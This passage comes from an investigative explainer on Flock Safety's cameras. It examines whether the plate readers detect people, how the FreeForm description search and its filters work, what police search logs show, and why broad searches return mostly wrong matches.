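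| Police can "track your suspect's movements" | Keefe | Flock webinar | Unstated, probably plate readers |
| Police followed a suspect into Kentucky | Keefe | Police officer in a Flock training video | Probably plate readers |
| Guardian Mode can "acquire and track" people walking | Keefe, as retold by Dwyer | Flock training videos | Condor |
| A camera turns to follow a walker | Keefe | A reporter's test on a trail | Condor |
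| Plate readers "also capture drivers and pedestrians" | BGR | None cited; Jordan says he found pictures of himself | Plate readers |
| FreeForm finds pedestrians | BGR | Flock's marketing | FreeForm, cameras unstated |
| Pedestrian searches cover a "national network" | BGR | None cited; conflicts with Flock's 2025 description | FreeForm |
| Flock has a nationwide network of pedestrian-tracking cameras | Durden | None for its size; the DeFlock map counts plate readers | Condor, confused with plate readers |
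| Police can see "months of travel history" | Durden | None cited; conflicts with the article's own 30 days | Plate readers |

### What the reports left unproved

None of the three reports established whether Flock indexes the pedestrians in plate reader images. Suppose a plate reader photographs a van while a woman with a red handbag is on the sidewalk behind it. Flock stores the picture under the van's plate, and an officer who looks up the van will see her. But an officer who searches for "woman with red handbag" will find that picture only if the software has also indexed her. BGR reported that pedestrians appear in the pictures and that Flock has a search tool that finds pedestrians, but it didn't show that the tool searches those pictures.

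Stanley had written for the ACLU that "we have to assume" Flock's searches could cover anything its cameras capture, including bystanders. That was a reasonable precaution given how little Flock had disclosed, but it was still an assumption. Flock has since said that people searches work only on its other cameras, not on its plate readers. 404 Media's later *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* proves that police have typed descriptions of people into FreeForm at least hundreds of times. But the text of a search doesn't show which cameras supplied the results. The obvious test is to run such a search on plate readers alone and see whether any people come up, but none of the June reports describes doing that.

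Keefe had good evidence that police can trace a car across a city or a state line, and that a single Condor camera can keep a walker in view. But the reports didn't show Flock's software recognizing the same pedestrian at one camera after another, so they didn't establish that the network can follow someone on foot all over town.

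## How the roadside plate readers detect people

Flock's plate readers detect people. *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on September 16, reported that software on the camera looks for people as well as vehicles, license plates and bicycles. The finding came from 404 Media and WIRED's joint analysis of data that hackers copied from one Flock camera. It answers part of what the June reports left open, but not whether anyone can later search for the people detected. That depends on what happens to a picture after the camera takes it and before an officer sees it.

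### From a passing car to a stored record

A plate reader starts taking pictures when it senses motion. The sensor works at up to 75 feet, according to Flock Safety's *FAQs*, and at that distance the camera covers a strip about 20 feet wide, or one and a half lanes. A motion sensor alone doesn't distinguish vehicles from people. In a teardown of an older Flock reader, the website CEHRP (2022) concluded that the camera would probably photograph anything that set off the sensor, including people and bicycles. Flock Safety (2025) still describes its Falcon reader as motion-activated, so this may well be true of newer models too.

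The camera then takes a burst of pictures. The camera's short shutter speed lets it capture several frames of a car traveling at up to 75 miles an hour, according to a fact sheet from the City of Los Altos, California. A car at that speed covers 110 feet a second, so it crosses the sensor's range in about two-thirds of a second.

The fact sheet contrasts the plate reader's fast shutter with a doorbell camera's slower one, which suits pedestrians. That fairly describes what each camera is for, but a fast shutter doesn't keep pedestrians out of the picture. In daylight it should make them sharper. At night they may hardly show unless the street is well lit, because the reader's infrared light picks out reflective surfaces such as license plates and leaves most other things dark.

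Software on the copied camera then selected the useful frames from the burst and cropped them before sending them over a cellular connection, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026), which summarizes the joint investigation. Flock's servers appear to read the plates. This matches a Flock Safety data sheet for the Falcon, in which cloud software identifies the characters on the plate and combines the vehicle's body type, color, bumper stickers and other features into a searchable "Vehicle Fingerprint."

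Flock then stores the result for its customers to search. The data sheet gives a limit of 30 days, but Flock has since shortened its default to seven days, unless local law requires something different, according to Flock Safety's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026). If a picture of a car also shows a pedestrian, the pedestrian's image presumably stays in the database for as long as the car's.

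If a camera photographs a woman on the sidewalk, it might discard the frame, or keep it but crop her out. Or Flock's servers might store a picture that includes her but label only the car.

### How software finds a person in a picture

Computer vision researchers call this task object detection. Developers train a detector on many pictures in which workers have drawn a box around each object and labeled it. Given a new picture, the detector proposes its own boxes, each with a class, such as "car" or "person," and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for the same object, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and drops the rest.

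Suppose a plate reader photographs a car while a pedestrian walks along the sidewalk to its right. There is a mailbox on the left. The picture is 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high, and the detector produces three boxes, with positions in pixels from the top left corner:

| What is really there | Class | Left to right | Top to bottom | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | Car | 310 to 720 | 280 to 610 | 0.97 |
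| A pedestrian | Person | 860 to 930 | 300 to 520 | 0.81 |
| A mailbox | Person | 120 to 160 | 330 to 450 | 0.34 |

The software then applies a threshold, the lowest score it will accept. With a threshold of 0.5, it reports the car and the pedestrian and ignores the mailbox. If an engineer raises the threshold to 0.9, it reports only the car. If she lowers it to 0.3, it reports the car, the pedestrian, and the mailbox, which it mislabels as a person.

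Raising the threshold removes the software's record of the pedestrian but leaves her in the picture. A company could therefore say truthfully that its software had detected nobody in a photograph that plainly shows a person.

The right setting depends on which mistake is worse. For an alarm in a closed parking garage, a customer might accept some false alerts to miss few intruders. Detections with higher scores are generally more reliable, but a score of 0.81 doesn't mean the detector is right 81% of the time. Developers have to test the detector on labeled pictures to learn how often detections with a given score are correct.

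The copied camera made errors of this kind with plates. Its software sometimes detected bumper stickers and other graphics as plates, and in one case an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. A higher threshold might have excluded the flag, but also some dirty or bent license plates.

A basic detector processes each picture separately. If the pedestrian appears in 20 frames, it produces 20 detections of a person and nothing that links them to the same woman. Linking them takes additional software, such as the kind that lets a Condor, Flock's movable video camera, follow someone.

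### What the copied camera contained

The hackers, a collective that calls itself stegan0gram, took the camera down from above a roadway. They gave its data to 404 Media and to a transparency nonprofit, Distributed Denial of Secrets, which passed it to WIRED. For each person it detects, the camera's software logs a position in the picture and a confidence score, according to Cox's article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026). This is much the same information as in the "person" rows of the table above.

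The camera's logs covered about 21 days, spread over several periods. During those days, the camera photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles and generated about 1.6 million images, an average of 32 per vehicle. TechSpot reports about 28 images for a typical vehicle and more than 100 for some, which would raise the average. Images without vehicles could also raise it, if the total includes any.

The camera logged around 3,300 vehicles on a typical day and 4,454 on its busiest. Twenty-one full days at the typical rate would be about 69,000 vehicles, so the logs probably include some partial days. Flock's national total works out to roughly 5,500 plate scans per camera per day, so this camera was fairly quiet.

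The 1.6 million figure counts images the camera generated, not images Flock received. The camera discarded many frames and cropped others. Its storage also sometimes filled up, and the logs record over 27,000 failed attempts to save a full-resolution picture, as well as tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and reboots.

The investigators also recovered 27,321 short video clips and ran tests on them. TechSpot reports that they found people in 11 of the clips, or about one in 2,500 if they tested every clip. All of these people were riding motorcycles, which might reassure a reader worried about pedestrians.

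I wouldn't generalize from that number, however, and neither should Flock's defenders.

Cox describes the clips as videos of vehicle detections, so the camera may never have saved a clip of someone walking by on an empty road. The clips are separate from the still images, and the 11 came from the investigators' tests, not from a count of what the camera detected in use. A plate reader beside a crosswalk would photograph far more pedestrians than one above a highway.

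The data calls for some caution because it came from people who are hostile to Flock and took the camera illegally. But two newsrooms analyzed it, and Flock didn't deny the finding. The company warned that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal, and said it had received no report through its vulnerability disclosure process and lacked the detail to assess the claims. That is a reasonable response to a security breach but a weak one on person detection, because Flock knows what software it installs and didn't need the hackers' files to deny that its readers detect people.

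The finding is hard to reconcile with a Flock Safety sales sheet, which says of its plate readers that "devices only capture vehicle data, not people." The 11 motorcyclists alone make that untrue as worded. Flock could fairly say that a rider is incidental to a picture of a motorcycle, but the camera has still captured a person.

Flock's denial of facial recognition held up better. *Flock cameras are tracking people as well as cars* (Arntz, 2026) reports that researchers found no evidence that the camera was actively using it. They couldn't check everything, because much of the camera's most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. These findings all come from one device, and other Flock readers may have different hardware and software.

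### Why a plate reader might look for people

Flock didn't explain what the person detections are for in its reply to the investigation, and several innocent uses are possible. One is to save power and data on a reader that runs on a solar panel and a cellular connection, by not uploading a burst of pictures every time a jogger sets off the motion sensor. This fits TechSpot's account of the camera selecting useful frames. However, a camera can discard frames without a vehicle by checking only for vehicles. Detecting people might help it avoid mistaking a pedestrian for a motorcycle, but it isn't essential.

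A better explanation is that detecting people may help the software identify bicycles and motorcycles. Flock's FAQs list both among the vehicle types that customers can search for, and a moving bicycle normally has a person on it. Software that also detects the rider could distinguish a bicycle in use from one on the back of a car.

Flock may also have started from a ready-made detector. Intel has published free models for traffic and security cameras that detect people, vehicles and bikes, the same list as on the copied camera except for license plates. Such a model would include person detection whether or not Flock wanted it. Or Flock may run similar software on its plate readers and its video cameras, and the video cameras need to detect people. There is no direct evidence for either possibility.

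*What is Flock?*, a handout in a local government's meeting papers, doesn't say that the camera detects people in order to leave them out. Flock didn't mention this either, though it would have been an excellent answer to the September reports. Such a purpose would be a more flattering explanation, and it may fit the handout's description of the readers as "deliberately avoiding the capture of unnecessary personal details about people." A person detector could help with that, for instance by choosing frames or crops without pedestrians.

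The bicycle and shared-software explanations therefore seem more likely than the privacy one. They would explain why the detector is there, but not what Flock does with its output.

### Whether detected people become searchable

The copied camera can't settle this, because Flock makes pictures searchable on its servers, which the hackers didn't breach. Even a complete copy of a camera's software wouldn't reveal every label the servers add later.

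Cropping makes it less likely that images of bystanders reach the servers. In the example above, the car's box ends at pixel 720 and the pedestrian's begins at 860, so cropping the picture to the car with a 50-pixel margin would remove her completely. If she were crossing the road just behind the car, she would still be in the uploaded picture. A motorcyclist would be too, because no useful crop of the motorcycle could remove the rider. How many bystanders remain in the uploaded pictures depends on how tightly Flock crops them.

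Some evidence suggests that Flock's search system stores "person" as a label. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* examined search logs from Dunwoody, Georgia, and found searches for "white t-shirt," "yellow backpack" and a person on a scooter, each with the tag "objectClass:person." The tag looks like a filter that limits results to objects a detector has classed as people. It doesn't show which cameras the system searched, so the logs are consistent with Flock's claim that people searches work only on cameras other than its plate readers.

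Flock also pays workers to label images of people, and detectors learn from this kind of labeling. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes training material and a work-tracking panel that Flock accidentally exposed online. The company was using workers in the Philippines, hired through the freelance site Upwork, to review and categorize footage that included people and vehicles in the United States. According to the article, Flock's software detects people and their clothing as well as vehicles and plates.

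If Flock trains its own person detectors, it is less likely to be using a ready-made model, though developers often take a ready-made model and train it further. The material doesn't show that any of the footage came from plate readers, since Flock also has video cameras designed to film people. But someone overseas may have looked at pictures of passersby whom police never searched for.

Benn Jordan, a YouTuber who had worked with security researchers and 404 Media to uncover flaws in Flock's cameras, made a stronger claim months before the September analysis. In the interview quoted in *Creepy Reality Behind the License Plate Cameras in Your Town*, he said the plate readers "can recognize people" and store pictures of them, including some of him.

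The September analysis supports Jordan's first point if "recognize" means detecting that a person is present, not identifying them. His second point is also more plausible now, because the copied camera had thousands of clips in its own storage. A reader could therefore hold pictures of Jordan even if Flock never uploaded them. If his pictures came from a plate reader and not a Condor, they prove that the reader captured and stored images of him, but not that an officer who searched for his description would have found them.

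### Whether the plate readers record video

Flock's older public text, still on the City of Bloomington website, says its cameras "take still images of cars." In July 2026, after the Los Angeles Police Department let its Flock contract expire, Langley told the television station ABC7 that the technology was simple and that a reader takes "a static picture of a car."

Flock had, however, been selling the readers with a promise of video. 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video* quotes a June 2025 blog post in which Flock promised that all existing plate readers would "soon stream live video and capture clips" through a free, optional software update. Customers would get the live video by the end of 2025, along with "basic video clips for every plate read." A launch post that Flock later deleted was headed "LPR Cameras Can Become Video Cameras." Langley himself told Forbes in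 2025 that police would be able to "open up the five nearest cameras in real time."

At least one police department seems to have received the update. Through a records request, an activist named Jason Hunyar obtained text messages from January 2026 in which a Flock employee asked a Dunwoody officer whether the department could live stream video from its plate readers yet. The officer said the feature had been on for about a month. That would mean it was turned on in December 2025, just within Flock's deadline.

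An undated Flock Safety page on what its plate readers do and don't do says customers "cannot access a live video feed from an LPR camera." Unless Flock has withdrawn live video, that page and the Dunwoody messages can't both be correct. Flock may have quietly withdrawn it after January, a possibility 404 Media raised. The company didn't immediately respond to 404 Media's questions.

The copied camera recorded video clips. Each of the 27,321 files lasted one or two seconds and had no sound. The camera took its bursts of still pictures separately and at a higher resolution, so the clips weren't just those stills in another form. They resemble the "basic video clips" that Flock had promised for every plate read. There were only about half as many clips as vehicles in the logs, but the clips and logs may cover different dates, and the camera was running out of storage.

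Langley's description was therefore incomplete at best, unless Flock had stopped the recording by July. The denial about live feeds is narrower and could still be correct, because a clip stored on a camera isn't a live feed and customers may not have been able to watch it.

Thousands of clips were still on this camera when the hackers copied it. That also conflicts with Flock's earlier statement that someone who got hold of a camera wouldn't be able to see its footage, because images stay on the device only briefly after upload. ZDNET, as excerpted by the research blog beSpacific, likewise said that Flock's vehicle records aren't stored inside the roadside cameras, which may be true of the searchable records.

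Clips this short show little more of a pedestrian than a still photograph does, since someone walking at an ordinary pace of about four and a half feet per second moves between four and nine feet in one. Live video would matter more, because an officer could watch anyone in view for as long as they stayed there, without a passing car to trigger the camera. The view would still be narrow and fixed. The Dunwoody officer described it as "small angles but cool for incidents if needed."

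## How police search footage for a person by description

FreeForm, Flock's search tool, lets police look for a person when they have no name or license plate. An officer types details such as a blue shirt and a cowboy hat and gets back pictures of people who fit them. Flock launched the tool in February 2025 as a search for vehicles, with examples such as "blue SUV with a racing stripe" (Flock Safety, 2025). By October, someone was using the Dunwoody, Georgia, police account to search for people with it.

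### From a typed phrase to a list of pictures

According to Flock Safety's product page *Flock FreeForm*, an officer types a phrase, can limit the search to certain camera zones, and reviews what the company calls "relevant visual matches." The search can include video that other agencies, businesses, campuses or neighboring properties have agreed to share. A moderation filter checks the phrase and either allows it, blocks it or warns the officer.

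WIRED reporters worked out more of the interface from the code that Flock sends to officers' browsers. TechRadar's summary of their findings, *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, reports that officers can rate results and that the system uses the ratings to refine the results page. The software displays a warning that AI can make mistakes, but TechRadar says there is no real way to judge how inaccurate the results might be.

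Police can also set up a search for someone who hasn't appeared on camera yet. Flock advertises this as "Get Alerts When Your Suspect Appears." WIRED found a watch list tool that lets an officer mark part of a city, where the video cameras then keep checking until they detect a person who fits the description. TechRadar's example is "person wearing scrubs," which would fit many of the people on the street near a hospital.

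Flock is also testing a broader AI tool with a small group of police partners. The tool can search for people within an area drawn on a map using only a physical description, according to a WIRED article quoted in Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police*. Flock says the tool is still in development and may change before it goes on sale.

On its product page, Flock doesn't name the model that connects a phrase to a picture or explain how the software ranks pictures by how well they fit. The next part therefore describes the usual method for this kind of search, which Flock probably uses in some form.

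### How software compares words with pictures

The usual method uses two models called encoders, one that converts a picture into a list of numbers and one that converts a phrase into a list of the same length. Developers train the two together on millions of captioned pictures, adjusting them until each picture's list resembles the list for its own caption more than the lists for other captions. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, made this approach popular.

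A search through a huge number of pictures can take seconds because a company can convert its stored pictures in advance. When an officer types a phrase, the software only has to convert the phrase and compare it with the stored lists.

The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists a and b, the formula is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Multiplying each number in list a by the number in the same position in list b, then adding the products, gives a · b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Dividing a · b by |a| × |b| gives 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

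Real encoders use hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the phrase "woman with red handbag" becomes (2, 1, 2), and a picture of such a woman becomes (1, 2, 2). The products are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8. Each list has a length of 3, because 4 + 1 + 4 and 1 + 4 + 4 both make 9. The similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), or about 0.89. Here is the same calculation for two more invented pictures:

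| Picture | Its numbers | a · b | Similarity to the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a red handbag | (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
| Man with a red backpack | (2, −1, 2) | 7 | 0.78 |
| Empty bench | (1, 2, −2) | 0 | 0.00 |

The software sorts the pictures by score, so the woman comes first and the man second. If no woman with a red handbag had passed the cameras that day, the man with the backpack would come first, because the closest picture always ranks first, even when it doesn't match the description. A company can hide results below a cutoff, but a high cutoff will also hide some true matches, especially in dark or blurry pictures.

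There is some evidence that Flock uses encoders, which accept any phrase. *The Platform*, van Pelt's article on the website HaveIBeenFlocked, reports that a Flock sales executive typed "unicycle" and "rocket car" into the search. If the software relied only on a fixed set of labels, somebody at Flock would have had to think of "rocket car" beforehand. But the logs don't show whether those searches found anything useful. Flock may well combine encoders with fixed labels, since it pays workers to label people in footage.

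The "objectClass:person" tag in Dunwoody's logs fits such a combination. In a search for "white t-shirt," the software could use the tag to select only pictures of people, then rank them by how well they match the phrase. Without the tag, the results might include a white T-shirt in a shop window.

### Which cameras a person search reaches

Flock says its person searches cover video cameras but never plate readers. *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program* (Thomas, 2026), an April blog post by the company's communications chief, distinguishes "Vehicle FreeForm," which works on plate readers, from the searches for people that work on video cameras, and says plate readers "never allow People FreeForm." The product page likewise advertises person results from "enabled video feeds" and vehicle results from both kinds of camera. An older company handout, *Flock Privacy Ethics*, also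 says the plate reader system can't search for "human characteristics, like race or gender."

These are all Flock's own statements, but some outside evidence supports them. According to TechRadar's summary, WIRED read the browser code and also concluded that a search for anything in the frame needs a full video camera. The code doesn't show everything that Flock's servers store, but it does show which searches the software offers, and officers can't run any others.

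HaveIBeenFlocked found in the Dunwoody logs that the filter blocked searches such as "car with two occupants" and "four people inside car." Those blocks would make sense if Flock wanted to keep people out of vehicle searches, including searches of plate reader pictures.

404 Media was therefore right to write that "some of the cameras" can find people, but the evidence doesn't support BGR's description of a national network of pedestrian searches. The person searches that 404 Media reviewed typically covered a smaller area than vehicle searches, although some queried "many hundreds" of cameras at once. In one example from 404 Media's article, cited in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, police in Florence, South Carolina, searched 61 cameras for "person with gun." These camera counts could be too high if the logs include plate readers that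 were part of a search but couldn't return people.

FreeForm works with more cameras than the Condor, Flock's movable video camera, though Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* describes it as a Condor feature. Plate readers support the vehicle version, and the product page lists "3rd-party video integration" as a feature. A store's existing security camera could presumably supply pictures of people if the store connected it to Flock and shared it with police.

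It is unclear whether officers can search for people in video from plate readers that can record or stream it. Dunwoody's readers apparently gained live video in December 2025, so they might count as an "enabled video feed." Thomas ruled this out with his "never" four months later, and the logs and WIRED's findings don't contradict him. On the evidence so far, an officer can search for people in video that the department or a partner has enabled, whoever made the camera, but not in the plate readers' pictures.

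### What the search logs contain

404 Media reported in July 2026 that police had used Flock at least hundreds of times to search for people. Their search terms included "person on skateboard," "person wearing orange vest and construction hat" and a description of a heavyset man in a black and white hat. Jalopnik's account of the article also lists "male with tattoos" and a search for a "white woman" with blonde hair that described her shirt, shorts and shoes. 404 Media found that some searches referred to race or signs of a person's political affiliation.

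At least two of those phrases may not have come from police. Van Pelt reports that the same Flock sales executive searched for "person on skateboard" and "person wearing orange vest and construction hat" in October 2025. The executive was using Dunwoody's police account, so other departments' logs would list the searches as Dunwoody's. An officer could have typed the same words, but that seems unlikely for the orange vest and construction hat.

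404 Media's count of police searches could therefore include some product demonstrations, though it is unclear how many. The main finding probably still holds, because many of the hundreds of searches could be demonstrations without changing it, and a search for an armed person in Florence looks like police work. But the most quotable examples are poor evidence of what officers look for.

404 Media illustrated its article with screenshots from HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that collects audit logs police departments release under public records laws. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that a handful of departments mistakenly released logs without removing the license plates, which exposed details of millions of searches. Flock responded by threatening the website and limiting what the public can get through records requests.

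HaveIBeenFlocked counts about 243 million searches in its dataset, which it calls incomplete because few governments make the logs easy to get and many redact them. "At least hundreds" is therefore a minimum, though it is tiny compared with 243 million. Officers overwhelmingly use Flock to look up cars. The site also warns that the person behind a search isn't necessarily a police officer.

The Dunwoody logs also contain 606 searches from August to December 2025 by an entity called "Flock Intelligence." HaveIBeenFlocked found 170 different typed phrases among them, only three of which were for people. The site couldn't identify the entity and suggested explanations ranging from harmless testing to employees selling information to criminals.

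A more ordinary explanation, and probably the right one, is that the log entries came from employees testing a new search tool called Flock Intelligence, or from the first customers using it. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported on August 7 that Flock was launching the tool, and the entries begin that month. If Flock's employees typed the entries, they were still searching a real town's cameras, but the entries would be little evidence of how police use the tool.

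Corvin (2026) reports that a different set of logs shows police using "loitering" labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. The technology news site Cybernews published the article, *Flock Camera Logs Show Police Tracking People for Hanging Around*, on September 10. Its summary refers to 1,200 logs, but its subheading refers to 1,200 cameras. The figure is more likely the number of logs, because the description of the article's main picture mentions cameras accessed over 1,000 times.

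The 1,200 loitering entries record an officer's purpose, whereas the FreeForm phrases in 404 Media's entries describe the person or thing the officer wants to find. An officer could enter "loitering" and then look up a plate, so the loitering entries can't be added to the count of searches by description. The label also doesn't show what else the officer knew. A man standing outside a store might be waiting for a bus, or he might match a description from last week's burglary.

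The loitering entries suggest that officers use the system for minor matters as well as for robberies and missing children. Without search by description, an officer would have to watch hours of video to find one man in a gray hoodie, and few would do that over loitering.

### The filter on racial and political terms

Flock told Tech Brew in September 2026 that it blocks searches for race, skin tone and ethnicity. Jalopnik had reported a similar denial in July, covering "race, ethnicity, religion, nationality." The search for a "white woman" in the logs may not disprove this, because Dunwoody's logs include searches that the filter blocked. Jalopnik doesn't report whether this one ran.

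Thomas's April post makes the denial harder to accept for that period. He writes that under the moderation policy, searches return nothing if they contain offensive terms such as racial slurs, or a person's name or other personal information. A search that might touch on First Amendment rights, such as freedom of religion or assembly, brings up a warning, and if the officer goes ahead, the system sends the search to a superior for review. Thomas doesn't mention race as an ordinary description, and a rule against slurs wouldn't block a search for "white woman".

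Flock may have tightened the filter since then. TechRadar reports that WIRED found blocks on some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, but the full list of blocked terms isn't public.

Blocking racial terms is also hard to do well. "White" and "black" are racial terms in "white woman" and colors in "white t-shirt," so the filter has to distinguish between the two uses. An officer can also leave out race and search for a proxy, such as a hairstyle or religious clothing. If Flock uses encoders, blocking a word stops an officer from searching for it directly but doesn't remove what the model has learned about people's appearance.

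404 Media reports that a Flock patent "mentions cameras detecting 'race.'" This suggests that someone at the company considered the possibility. The patent is weak evidence that Flock's software has ever sorted people by race, because companies often patent features they never build, and inventors tend to describe their inventions broadly to stop competitors from copying close variations.

The filter is looser on politics. HaveIBeenFlocked found that searches for Trump bumper stickers and "don't tread on me" flags went through after a warning, which matches the warning rule in Thomas's post. But Thomas also writes that test searches for a cross bumper sticker, a Star of David or a Japanese flag "should not return results," which is a block rather than a warning. He may have meant that religion and nationality get stricter treatment than politics, but he doesn't say so.

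The filter also reacts to searches that seem to pose little threat to civil liberties. It blocked "crazy looking car" and warned about a pink breast cancer awareness plate. These look like the mistakes of an automated classifier that reacts to the general tone of a phrase. Such mistakes are roughly what one would expect from a filter that has to handle anything an officer might type.

Flock says it searched for some sensitive terms itself to test the filter. A 404 Media report on "Flock City PD," a demonstration account that searched real cameras, lists "coexist bumper sticker," "white truck with a trump sticker" and "Star of David" among the searches. Thomas is right that testing a filter on the phrases it should catch is sensible, but Flock could do it on staged footage instead of a town's live cameras.

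The filter also didn't cover the reason that officers enter separately when they search for a plate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) found hundreds of plate searches between June 2024 and October 2025 with terms such as "roma" and a slur for Romani people, many with no mention of a suspected crime. Apparently none of the agencies flagged them. TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026) reports that officers typed their reasons into an open text field until Flock recently changed it. A list of approved reasons will keep slurs out of the logs, but it won't stop an officer from choosing someone to search for because of their ethnicity.

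### Why most results can be wrong

A search through many pictures can return mostly wrong results even if the software rarely makes a mistake. Suppose a department searches one day's video from 200 cameras, each of which has stored 3,000 pictures of people, and the suspect is in five of those 600,000 pictures. If the software finds 90% of the true matches and wrongly returns 0.1% of the other pictures, the department gets four or five pictures of the suspect and about 600 of other people. These rates are invented because Flock's product page doesn't give any.

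- Correct results: 90% of 5 is 4.5.
- Wrong results: 0.1% of 599,995 is about 600.
- Share of results that are correct: 4.5 out of 604.5, or about 0.7%.

The software wrongly matches only 1 in every 1,000 pictures that don't show the suspect, but there are so many of these pictures that it returns 600 wrong matches and only five correct ones. More than 99% of the pictures it returns therefore show someone else. The 600 wrong pictures might show fewer than 600 people, because the same man in a similar hat could appear many times.

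An officer probably wouldn't scroll through all 604. The software ranks its results by similarity to the description, and Bloomberg Law describes Flock Intelligence as returning "a few dozen relevant images" in seconds. The officer may find the suspect on the first screen if the true matches score highest, but if the suspect never passed a camera, that screen will show a few dozen strangers.

Narrowing the search helps more. Suppose the officer searches only the cameras near the robbery for the hour afterward, which leaves 6,000 pictures, including the same five of the suspect. At the same error rates, the search would return about six wrong results and 4.5 correct ones, so about 43% would be correct. So searching hundreds of cameras for a vague description is bad police work as well as a privacy problem.

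At the rates above, a watch-list alert that checked 600,000 new pictures a day would produce about 600 false alarms daily, even if the suspect had left the state. Flock would almost certainly set a higher cutoff for alerts to avoid this, but the system would then miss more true matches.

The other problem is that a description can fit many people, and better software won't solve that. A search for "male with tattoos" might return 300 men, all of them with tattoos. If police are looking for one of them, the other 299 fit the description but are the wrong people.

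Flock relies on officers to verify matches, but a recent case involving a license plate suggests that they don't always check carefully. Schneier on Security recounts how police arrested a writer driving a borrowed Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM because someone had reported a stolen plate as 34 DTM. Thomas said the software had worked as instructed and that Flock tries to train officers to verify a match.

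A license plate gives an officer something exact to check, but with a description, the officer has to compare a picture from a parking lot with a witness's memory of a detail such as a hat. If the picture shows the wrong man, the officer may not be able to tell from the picture alone.

Wrong results could also lead Flock's customers to keep someone's picture for longer. Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, has criticized a Flock feature called Evidence Mode, which pauses the deletion of data. He argues that even if the pause applied only to the hits from a search, it would preserve location data about people police don't suspect of anything. If the feature covers person searches, most of the pictures saved after the 600,000-picture search would show people other than the one police were looking for.

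### Flock's case for searching by description

Flock's main defense is that FreeForm doesn't use facial recognition. Flock Safety's *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026) says people searches rely on clothing, visible accessories or objects, and associated vehicles, and that the tool isn't "designed to identify a specific person." The logs and WIRED's findings are consistent with this. The lack of facial recognition protects people, because an officer can't upload a protester's photograph and get a name, and a search based on clothing stops working once the person changes clothes.

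But it doesn't answer the objection that police can find a person without knowing their name. In the same article, Flock describes a hospital using FreeForm "to identify and track a reported threat across the property in real time." The guards can do this without learning who the person is. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told 404 Media that police can now search video the way they search text, which he said greatly increases surveillance even without face recognition.

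Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told 404 Media that towns were victims of a "bait-and-switch" because Flock had pitched them a tool for catching stolen cars and finding missing kids. That criticism is fair for towns that bought plate readers and later added video without a new public debate, but less so for a town that bought a Condor, which Flock openly sells for watching people.

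Flock also points to its audit logs. Thomas writes that "every search in the Flock system is permanently logged and auditable." Outsiders would know very little about person searches without those logs, so Flock deserves some credit for keeping them. HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* says Flock announced that it doesn't log searches it flags as problematic, which would contradict Thomas. But the announcement seems to have been about rejected reasons, because blocked FreeForm phrases appear in Dunwoody's logs.

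The bigger weakness is that a log records a search only after an officer has decided to run it. Agencies also no longer see the names of outside officers who search their cameras. A log can also be misleading about who searched, as when the sales executive ran searches under Dunwoody's account.

Flock will require all police customers to use an automated auditing tool by January 1, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026). The tool flags abnormal searches and locks the user out until the department has reviewed them. This should help catch an officer who looks up a former girlfriend hundreds of times. A single search for a woman in a particular T-shirt at a protest doesn't form a pattern, so the tool is less likely to flag it.

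Flock's strongest argument for the tool is that it can find missing people. Police can't search by license plate for a child who wanders off or a man with dementia who walks out of a care home on foot, but the family can usually describe the person's clothes. Few people would object to this kind of search. It is urgent and covers a small area over a few hours, and errors do the least harm under those conditions.

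Flock's published figures don't show how often police find people by searching for a description. Flock Safety's *Not all LPRs are created equal* says the company helped locate more than 10,000 missing people in 2025, but the page advertises plate readers, and police can find many missing people through their cars. *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) describes a searchable collection of more than 3,000 cases that Flock published in November, covering missing people, suspects and recovered vehicles. If Flock marked the cases in which officers found someone on foot by typing a description, the public could judge how much good the tool does.

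## How Flock's video cameras and drones follow a person

A Condor, Flock's movable video camera, can keep a person in view until they leave its line of sight. Most FreeForm searches cover pictures already taken, but a Condor in Guardian Mode responds while the person is still walking past. Flock's drones can follow someone over a much larger area because they can fly around corners where a pole-mounted camera would lose the person.

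### Keeping a walker in the picture

Flock's advertising for Guardian Mode describes what the camera does, with little about the method. Other companies sell similar features, and the usual method is well known. Sunell's *Active Deterrence Series*, another maker's product page, describes a camera that detects a target and then pans, tilts and zooms to hold it in the center of the frame. The software repeats these steps many times a second:

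1. Detect the people in the new frame and draw a box around each.
2. Match each box to a person in the previous frame, usually by position and sometimes also by appearance.
3. Measure how far the chosen person is from the center of the picture.
4. Turn and zoom the lens to correct the difference.

Flock Safety's sales sheet *Solar-Powered Condor PTZ* (2025) describes a camera with two lenses, one with a 90-degree view and one that zooms in to a 5-degree view. The wide picture is 1,920 pixels across. To work through one correction, suppose both lenses point straight across a park, and a woman is walking to the right on a path 100 feet away.

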